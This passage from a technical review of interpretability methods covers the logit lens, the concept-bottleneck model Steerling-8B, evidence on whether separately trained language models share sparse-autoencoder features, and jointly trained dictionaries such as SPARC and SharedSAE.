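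$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model is asked for the capital of France and "Paris" already gets the highest probability halfway through the model, it has probably found the answer by then. The method needs no training, and every entry has a name.

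The logit lens assumes that earlier layers write information in the directions that the last step reads. If later layers transform a direction first, the lens will show wrong or meaningless tokens. One could correct for this by reading *WJh* instead of *Wh*, where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in *h* would change the final hidden state. This accounts for the later layers only approximately, because they are not linear and *J* varies from text to text.

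Even with a perfect correction, the list itself would still have limits. Valois and colleagues give the example of "vegetarian", a concept whose words, such as "meatless" and "herbivore", all consist of several tokens. Other states may have no natural word. A model could also represent that a user is being sarcastic without making "sarcastic" a likely next token. Models with different tokenisers have different vocabularies, so they share only part of the list.

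Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) describe a hidden state in free text rather than with entries from a list. A sentence can express a combination of ideas that no single token expresses. But two models' descriptions have no shared entries to count or match, so somebody has to judge whether two different sentences mean the same thing.

### Training a model to use named concepts

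All these methods look for named concepts in a model that wasn't trained to use them. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, first predicts which named concepts are present in the input and then computes its answer from those predictions. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that a strict bottleneck can lose information that the task needs but the list doesn't cover. Hybrid versions protect accuracy by adding a side channel for everything else, but the model may then rely mostly on that channel.

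The largest test of the idea so far is probably Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained at the company Guide Labs and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It is a diffusion language model that fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 and does not have to write strictly from left to right.

The researchers found no existing list broad enough, so they made one from text before training the model. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and had the language model name the rest. They then merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts, and added short lists for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment,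 which brought the total to 33,732. Science makes up 38% of the list and medicine 8%, which reflects the text they sampled.

A language model wrote the names, so nine people checked whether the concepts were recognisable. For 100 concepts, they saw only the most characteristic words of each and tried to name it. They found the words clearly recognisable as a concept in 55% of their answers and incoherent in 17%. In a second round with 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. The language model's names therefore describe their clusters well, but a fair number of the clusters are vague.

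A smaller model then assigned concepts to all 11 billion passages of the training data. An AI judge rated the relevance of its assignments on held-out passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, so Steerling-8B learned from rather noisy labels.

### How much goes through the names

The concept layer sits just before the model's last step and splits each hidden state into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_i K_i+\sum_j u_j U_j+\varepsilon.$$

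Each *K* is a vector that the model learns for one named concept, and *k*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the concept is present. The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. There are about 101,000 of these, three times the number of named concepts. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for a token. The remainder *ε* is whatever the two sums don't capture. Because the last step is linear, the score of every output token splits exactly into contributions from the two sums and the remainder.

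The parts add up to *h* exactly because the remainder is defined as the difference between *h* and the two sums. This would be true with any vectors, so the split is informative only if training makes the model put its information into the named part. To encourage this, Madsen and colleagues train the model to predict the concept labels, often substitute the correct labels for its predictions early in training, and randomly remove some of the remainder so that the model cannot depend on it.

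The researchers compare the sizes of the contributions to an output score, ignoring their signs. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total, and the remainder, which bypasses them, accounts for 12.4%. The 87.6% figure does not separate named from unnamed concepts. The concept share would be 87.5% if the named concepts contributed 6 points to a score, the unnamed ones 1 and the remainder 1, but it would be the same if the named concepts contributed 1 and the unnamed ones 6. Most of the total could therefore come from concepts outside the list. The researchers also tried removing the remainder, which makes the concept share 100% by construction, but performance suffered so much that they kept it.

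Their measure of how well the model detects named concepts is similarly hard to interpret. The error is just 0.002 per concept, but the labelling model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each held-out passage. By a rough calculation, giving every concept the same tiny probability on every passage, without reading the text, would produce an error of about 0.0023.

### What the concept layer costs

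Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, slightly above LLaMA 2 7B, an ordinary open model from 2023 (48.2%), but well below two from 2024, LLaMA 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The models in the comparison used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power for training, so a gap would be likely even without a concept layer. They also differ from Steerling-8B in their training data, and most of them generate text from left to right. These differences make it impossible to tell from the scores how much the concept layer itself lowers performance.

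Madsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power, and that the penalty does not grow. This is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend look better than it is. The list has the same length for every model, so the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters of a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% of those of Steerling-8B. This severely handicaps the smallest models, and part of the improvement with size comes from that handicap shrinking. The comparison does not include a version of Steerling-8B without the layer, which would settle the question.

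### Whether the names have the right effect

Every named concept has a vector that can be used to steer the model. The researchers steered it with 72 random concepts, and an AI judge rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each concept appeared in the output and how well the text read.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after first training stage | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after first training stage | 0.91 | 1.59 |
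| Steering, after first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was considerably worse. After the first stage, some of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They thought this was because the model's training had not included such interventions, so in the second stage they trained it to respond to them. The named concepts clearly can affect the output, but a model trained to respond to added vectors may respond well to them without relying much on the same concepts in normal use.

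The fixed list makes models easier to compare. Madsen and colleagues used the same concepts for all the smaller models with a concept layer, including ones that predict the next token and ones that fill in hidden tokens. Each concept has the same name in every model, so nobody has to match entries afterwards. To check whether the learned vectors suit their names, the researchers multiplied each concept's vector by the output matrix, much as the logit lens does with a hidden state, and asked an AI judge whether the highest-scoring tokens fitted the name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5, and in the smaller models the fit generally improved with more training data.

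Even a shared name doesn't guarantee that a concept has the same content in two models. The researchers give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. If this happened in one model and not in another, comparing the two by name would miss the difference, and steering with "sports" could have different side effects. The concepts that aren't on the list are a more basic problem, because each model learns its own and they have no names to match. They make up three quarters of the concepts in Steerling-8B.

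## Do separately trained models contain the same features?

Madsen and colleagues could compare their models by concept name because they trained them all on the same list of concepts. For models trained without such a list, a shared codebook makes sense only if the models learned similar features on their own. The universality hypothesis is that they did, and it has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the models have the same individual features, so most entries in one model's dictionary have a counterpart in the other's. In the weak version, the models arrange their hidden states in a similar way overall, but there may be no single correct way to divide that arrangement into entries.

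### Why models might converge

All language models learn to predict human writing, and people write about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training goals and data differ. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as two projections of the same reality, and they expect larger models and more varied training to bring representations closer together.

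Researchers usually test this by comparing how models arrange the same inputs. For example, two models might both place a sentence about cats nearer to one about dogs than to one about tax law, even if their vectors have different lengths. Such a match doesn't show which directions stand for concepts, so it supports the weak version of universality more than the strong one.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), however, discusses a critique by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and concludes that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between inputs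 converge as models grow, but that the trend weakens under measures that require closer agreement about distances.

Koepke and colleagues (2026) also challenge the hypothesis, but they focus on convergence across modalities, such as between images and text. Two language models are an easier case because they are trained on the same kind of data, and often on many of the same web pages. The hypothesis could therefore hold between language models even if it fails between images and text.

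### What next-token prediction might guarantee

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a mathematical argument for why language models would learn common concepts. They suppose that hidden, discrete concepts *c*, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context *x* and the next token *y*:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c).$$

A language model never sees the concepts. Let *f*(*x*) be its final hidden state and *g*(*y*) its output vector for the token *y*. If it predicts perfectly, its probabilities equal the true ones. Comparing a token *y* with a fixed reference token *y*<sub>0</sub> then gives

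$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x).$$

Bayes' rule makes it possible to rewrite the right-hand side using the probability of each combination of concepts given the context. With as many of these equations as *f*(*x*) has components, one can solve for the hidden state:

$$f(x)\approx A\,u(x)+b.$$

Here *u*(*x*) lists the logarithms of those probabilities, known as log-posteriors, and *A* and *b* are constants for each model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version in which *u* has one entry for each value of each concept, rather than one for each combination of values. For 20 concepts with two values each, this shortens the list from over a million entries to 40.

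Suppose one concept is whether the text is French or English. In the derivation, the two values contribute along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the odds. The contribution is 0 if both languages are equally likely and about 4.6 if French is 99% likely. The linear representation hypothesis describes this kind of direction. Two models that met the assumptions would have different matrices *A* but the same list *u*, which a shared codebook could describe.

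The assumption that the token vectors are varied enough for the equations to have a unique solution almost certainly holds for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Other assumptions are doubtful for real text. One is that the model predicts perfectly, which no model does. Another, implied by the formula for *p*(*x*, *y*), is that the next token depends on the context only through the concepts. If a text is about to repeat a phone number, the next digit depends on the exact digits before it, so those digits would have to count as concepts too.

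The context also has to determine the concepts almost completely. Liu and colleagues mention a speaker's intent and tone as concepts that may not show in a sentence. Their theorem includes an error term for this uncertainty, but the simple linear formula holds only as the uncertainty approaches zero. After the first few words of a document, the topic and the writer's attitude are usually still unclear.

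Another condition is that the likely concepts change little from one token to another. The argument for it is that each token comes from only a few concepts, while each concept can produce many tokens. But "bonjour" makes French almost certain and "hello" makes it unlikely, so this pair violates the condition. The 2025 version weakens the condition by applying it only to the tokens used in the equations, but those tokens must still cover every dimension of the space. It also assumes that, given the context, swapping one of these tokens for another barely changes the concepts' probabilities.

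Even if all the assumptions held, the result would describe only the vector just before the model's last step, whereas researchers mostly train SAEs on earlier layers. They would also still have to recover the list *u* from the hidden states. *Concept Component Analysis* calls this problem ill-posed, because many different lists and matrices produce the same hidden states. To solve it, the paper assumes that only a few concepts are active at once. SAEs make a similar assumption, but a zero entry in an SAE means that the feature is absent, whereas a log-posterior of zero means that the concept is certainly present. The theory is therefore a reason to expect a common linear structure, but it doesn't imply that two SAEs will find the same entries.

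### Matching entries after training

The most direct test is to train SAEs on each model separately and look for matching entries afterwards. Researchers run both models on the same text and record how strongly each entry fires on each token. If *a* is the strength of an entry in the first model and *b* that of an entry in the second, their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)\big]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b},$$

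where *ā* and *b̄* are the averages and the two *σ* the standard deviations. Each entry is then paired with the one it correlates with most. Two entries that always fire together, with strengths in constant proportion, have a correlation of 1.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models trained on the same dataset: Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. The average correlation between a Pythia entry and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, and more than 30% of entries had a match above 0.95. The models' neurons showed almost no similarity.

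They also measured how well entries match when less has changed. The average was 0.76 with a second Pythia model trained from a different random starting point, and 0.81 with a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowers the average only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.74. Roughly three quarters of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect match remains even when both sets of SAEs are trained on the same model. The comparison with Mamba had a small advantage, because Mamba's extra layers offer twice as many candidates for each match.

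The closest matches, with correlations near 1, are typically simple entries that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Since both models receive the same tokens as input, an entry that only detects commas could have a near-perfect match in almost any model. More complex entries mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such entries can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. A moderate correlation may therefore occur between entries with the same meaning or, equally, between entries whose meanings differ.

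Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the weak version of universality on pairs of related models. They paired entries by correlation, then removed pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their strongest tokens, and cases where several entries had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

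The researchers then compared how the decoder directions of the remaining entries are arranged in the two models. Their main measure, SVCCA, drops the directions along which the entries vary least. It then finds weighted sums of the coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and averages those correlations. Rotating either space does not change the score. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the entries at random.

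Groups of entries with related meanings often matched too. In two Pythia models, 24 entries about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Other results were weaker. For a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs passed the filters, and these scored 0.3. In a comparison of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 21 entries about countries scored 0.39, not significantly better than the 0.17 for random pairings.

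The similarity could come from the text instead of from what the models learned. To test this, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights and compared them with SAEs trained on the real model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the text alone doesn't explain the similarity. The 1% figure is weak evidence, though, because the SAEs they trained themselves, on 100 million tokens, generally left only around 2% to 4% of pairs.

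The high scores apply only to the one-fifth of pairs that passed the filters. The pairings for the Gemma models are based on just 22,500 tokens. An entry that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about 22 times in that sample, so many of its correlations would be unreliable. Each comparison was also between models from the same family with a common tokeniser, so it is unclear how much of the result would carry over to models from different companies.

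### Different dictionaries for the same model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that training an SAE twice on the same model often produces different entries, which suggests that SAEs don't simply uncover a model's features. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

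Paulo and Belrose matched entries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than two random directions in 768 dimensions but far from identical.

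By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of unmatched entries. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many of the unshared entries are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label predicted fairly well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same entry. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

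The size of the dictionary also affects what its entries represent. A small SAE might have one entry for legal text, while a larger one has separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings. This is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that entries are not basic units, because they change with dictionary size. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues also trained a "meta SAE" that breaks entries into more specific ones.

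Splitting can leave gaps in the general entries. If a dictionary has an entry for words starting with L and another for "lion", the general entry may not activate on "lion". Someone comparing two models could then conclude that only one of them represents the word's first letter, when the difference is that only one dictionary has an entry for "lion". Training both SAEs with the same number of entries doesn't rule this out, since the two may split different concepts.

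### Do the unstable entries matter?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which entries fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the entry's own. On average, about 75% of an SAE's entries reappeared in another SAE. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

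These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's. The rule is more lenient, since it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are half the size, but the models are different too. The type of SAE also makes a large difference, as a selection of the results on GPT-2 shows:

| SAE type | Average active entries | FVE | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
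| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable type of SAE is also the worst at reconstructing hidden states. JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct them as well as the denser TopK version and are more stable, but they use more active entries. Wang and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, so their score of 0.81 for two sets of SAEs on the same model may be higher than TopK SAEs would give.

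The unstable entries contributed much less to the reconstruction than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries fire less often. Removing the unstable entries still barely affected the reconstruction, and it harmed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones did. Unstable entries also tended to respond to surface details. Their automatic labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable entries.

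Together, the directions of the unstable entries lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the space, and this part is much the same in every run. If several features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe that plane, and each SAE may settle on a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. SAEs reliably recovered the 80 features that pointed in general directions, but entries for the 20 features confined to one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

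Longer training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SAE training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK, a variant that applies the TopK limit across a whole batch, 2% of entries matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at both points, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries are reproducible.

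Even entries that the encoder and decoder both match can represent different concepts. In one of their examples, an entry for medical topics matched one for mathematical expressions and code, with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In two of the three pairs they present, both entries have the same index number in their dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, fully independent runs might agree even less.

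Researchers have proposed several remedies, including combining SAEs from different seeds, putting the entries in a fixed order and training on text the model itself wrote. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed hidden states about as well as an ordinary SAE. A mostly reproducible dictionary is therefore possible for one model, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

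### Sharing across human languages

Testing whether languages share entries avoids part of this problem, because it needs only one SAE. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and looked for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. Many of these concepts had entries that respond across many languages.

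They then removed only the multilingual entries, and the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts fell nearly to chance in every language. If each language had its own entry for the plural, that entry would have remained and the classifiers could have used it. Like other classifier tests, this one mainly shows where the information is. The researchers also used the entries to make targeted changes to the models' behaviour in a translation task, which is better evidence that the models use them.

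Other entries belong to a single language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each entry of published SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B fires in 15 languages. They rescaled the 15 frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{15}p_k\ln p_k.$$

An entry that fires in only one language scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all 15 scores about 2.7. To count as language-specific, an entry also had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language. It also had to fire less than half as often in any other language.

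Of about two million entries, 540 passed. The number is low partly because the filter is so strict that an entry for one common French word, though specific to French, would fire far too rarely to pass. Suppressing the selected entries made the model worse at predicting text in their language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could shift the output towards their language. Their automatic labels can omit this role. For example, the labels of two English entries mention conversational fragments, numbers and dates, but not English.

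Entries shared by at least nine of the languages are mostly in the early and middle layers, while most language-specific entries are in the middle and late layers. This fits the view that a model first converts different languages into a common form and later converts the result back into a particular language. A codebook for the middle layers could therefore use mostly the same entries for many languages, but one for the late layers would need more language-specific entries.

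### Similar geometry or the same entries?

The weak version of universality has better support, but only if "similar" is defined fairly loosely. SVCCA can rotate and stretch each space before comparing them. Lan and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which compares the distances between entries in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. The two Gemma 2 models that scored 0.70 on SVCCA scored 0.195 on this measure. Random pairing scored only 0.0004, so the similarity is real, but 0.195 is still low. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also found that agreement weakened as the measure became stricter.

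Only some of a dictionary's entries have close counterparts in separately trained models. Simple entries that respond to particular tokens have them even in a model with a different architecture. Many of the entries that matter most for reconstruction also reappear when researchers retrain an SAE on the same model. There is much less evidence that complex entries have exact counterparts in other models. If a complex entry has no match, the models may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided the same information differently. Comparing two SAEs trained on one model shows how often SAEs divide the same information differently.

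Joint training deals with the problem by making the models use common entries from the start.

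## How is one dictionary trained over several language models?

In joint training, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one numbered list of entries. Researchers first tried this on vision models, and Ognev and colleagues extended it to language models in 2026 with SharedSAE. The training has to make each entry stand for the same thing in every model.

### One model encodes and all models decode

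Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) introduced Universal Sparse Autoencoders for vision models. At each training step, the method picks one model *i* at random and encodes its state into a sparse code *z*. Every model *j* then tries to rebuild its own state for the same image from that code:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E_i(x_i)\big),\qquad \hat{x}_j=D_j(z)\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Suppose model A's encoder activates entry 7 for a picture of a dog. Model B can rebuild its own state from that code only if its decoder column for entry 7 points in B's direction for dogs. At other steps, B does the encoding and A's decoder has to rebuild A's state from B's code. Over many steps, this should lead both models to use entry 7 for dogs, but it doesn't guarantee it. If B's encoder activates entry 12 for dogs, both decoders can learn to map entries 7 and 12 to their own model's direction for dogs.

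In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) found that models often do use different entries. They trained a Universal SAE with 8,192 entries on the image model DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders. Only 45.3% of the entries ever fired in all three, while 51.3% fired in just one or two and the rest never fired.

### Choosing the entries together

SPARC makes the models choose their entries together. Each model *s* gives every entry a score, and the method adds up the scores and applies TopK once, to the total:

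$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_s h^s\Big).$$

All the models then use the entries in *I*, but each uses its own scores as the strengths, because the right strength for an entry may differ between models. The training objective also includes a cross-reconstruction loss, which penalises errors when a model's decoder rebuilds that model's state from another model's code.

To test whether an entry has the same content in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images on which it fired most strongly in each model, counted the labels people had given them, and scored the overlap between the two sets of counts. If one set has 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other has 30 dogs and 20 cats, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67. SPARC averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for the Universal SAE. It scored 0.73 without the cross-reconstruction loss and 0.26 when each model chose its own entries,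 so joint selection contributes more to the score than the loss does. However, the models also chose their entries jointly during this test, so an entry could fire only on images for which they had selected it together.

Joint selection can lower a model's FVE, because the entries are no longer chosen to suit that model alone. Compared with independent selection, it lowered the FVE for CLIP's caption encoder from 0.874 to 0.725, but raised DINO's from 0.069 to 0.690. In another test on three sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole caption into one vector, independent selection did better than joint selection for every combination of source and target model. These results left it unclear whether joint selection would help with language models.

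Two other features of SPARC are awkward for language models. It chooses entries using the scores from all the models, so studying one model requires running the others too. It also adds the scores without balancing them, so a model with large scores can dominate the choice. According to Ognev and colleagues, SPARC reduces this problem by rescaling every hidden state to length 1, which discards the state's original length.

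### Matching the text across tokenizers

Ognev and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. To train a shared dictionary, they needed hidden states from points where all four models had read the same text. Token positions don't always line up across models, because one tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9".

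The procedure moves through the four token sequences in parallel, comparing a piece of text from each. Each piece starts as one token. If the pieces match, ignoring capitalization and spacing, the procedure records the match. Otherwise, it adds the next token to the shortest piece and compares again. In the example, "198" is shorter than "1989", so the procedure adds "9" and the pieces match. It then keeps each model's hidden state at the last token of its piece, by which point the model has read the whole piece.

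If any model needs more than 16 tokens for a piece, the procedure skips the rest of that chunk of text. This happened in nine of about 11,500 chunks. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and two contained long strings of digits. For 93% of pieces, one token from each model was enough. The corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contains educational web pages in English, so alignment would probably be harder in languages whose scripts tokenizers break into small fragments.

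The result was 4 million aligned positions, of which 3.9 million were used for training. That is far fewer than the billions of tokens used to train most published SAEs.

### The encoders and the vote

Each model *m* has its own encoder, which scores the shared entries in the same way as an ordinary SAE:

$$z_m=W^m_{\text{enc}}(x_m-b_m)+b^m_{\text{lat}},\qquad a_m=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_m).$$

The typical length of a hidden state differs about a thousandfold among the four models, so the sizes of their codes can differ greatly too. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each code by its length before adding them up. Half of the time during training, this joint vote chooses the entries:

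$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_{m}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert+\epsilon}\Big).$$

The small number *ε* only prevents division by zero. Suppose there are two models, four entries and *k* = 2. The first model's code is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the second's is (0, 0, 300, 400). Without the division, their sum is (3, 1, 300, 400), so TopK keeps entries 3 and 4. The first model has zeros for both, so nothing remains of its code and its decoder can only return a constant.

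The two codes have lengths of about 3.16 and 500. Dividing each code by its length gives (0.95, 0.32, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which sum to (0.95, 0.32, 0.6, 0.8). TopK now keeps entries 1 and 4, one from each model. The division affects only which entries are kept. The models' states are still rebuilt with the original strengths, 3 for entry 1 in the first model and 400 for entry 4 in the second.

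In the other half of the training steps, one model chosen at random selects the entries alone, and all four models have to use its selection:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k(a_u),\qquad u \text{ chosen at random}.$$

This prepares each encoder to choose entries without input from the other models. After training, a researcher can run one model with its own encoder and decoder, without the other three.

### Two kinds of reconstruction

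A model first rebuilds its own state from its own strengths for the chosen entries. Here **1**<sub>*I*</sub> is 1 for those entries and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component:

$$\hat{x}_m=W^m_{\text{dec}}\,(a_m\odot \mathbf{1}_I)+b_m.$$

For cross-reconstruction, the decoder of model *m′* receives the code of model *m* instead. Because the codes differ in size, the method first rescales the scores of *m* to the length of those of *m′*:

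$$z_{m\to m'}=\frac{\lVert z_{m'}\rVert}{\lVert z_m\rVert}\,z_m,\qquad \hat{x}_{m\to m'}=W^{m'}_{\text{dec}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{m\to m'})\odot\mathbf{1}_I\big)+b_{m'}.$$

In the example, the first model's strength of 3 for entry 1 becomes about 474 in the second model's units. The second model's decoder receives this value but nothing for entry 4, which the second model's own code used, so it rebuilds the state badly. This error shrinks only if the two models use the same entries in similar proportions.

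The full objective averages both kinds of error over the *N* models:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_m \mathrm{err}(x_m,\hat{x}_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}\mathrm{err}(x_{m'},\hat{x}_{m\to m'})+\frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The error and the last term, which discourages dead entries, are the same as for an ordinary TopK SAE. Four models require 4 self-reconstructions and 12 cross-reconstructions at each step, and ten models would require 10 and 90. Training takes little compute at the present scale. The final run with four models took about four hours on one GPU.

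### Reconstruction

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with four dedicated SAEs, a Universal SAE and SPARC. They gave every method the same aligned data, 32,768 dictionary entries and a limit of 128 active entries. All scores in the table are averages over the four language models. The last column shows how well a model predicts the next token when the rebuilt state replaces the real one. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than with the average state.

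| Method | FVE, joint choice | FVE, one model choosing alone | FVE, another model's state | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.770 |

SharedSAE's FVE of 0.803 is 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' score, but it leaves about a sixth more variation unexplained (0.197 instead of 0.169). Reconstruction is generally slightly better when entries are selected for each model separately rather than jointly, because all 128 places can then go to entries that suit that model. A crosscoder, another kind of joint dictionary, reached an FVE of only 0.574.

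SPARC's low score for a model choosing alone is mostly due to Gemma, which scores 0.251. On the other three models, SPARC averages 0.734, close to the Universal SAE's 0.751. SharedSAE averages 0.798 on those three, so it still leads, but by much less.

The models' behaviour changes somewhat, despite the very good prediction figures. Ognev and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. For Qwen3, it was 0.186 with the dedicated SAE and 0.309 with SharedSAE. The difference was smaller for the other three models.

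The paper also reports that SharedSAE recovers predictions better than dedicated SAEs with a matched training budget on three of the four models. This comparison is doubtful because the dedicated SAEs made eight passes through the data, while the figures for SharedSAE are identical to those of the fully trained version, which made about 60. Even the fully trained dedicated SAEs were trained on only 3.9 million positions, so SAEs trained on far more data might perform better.

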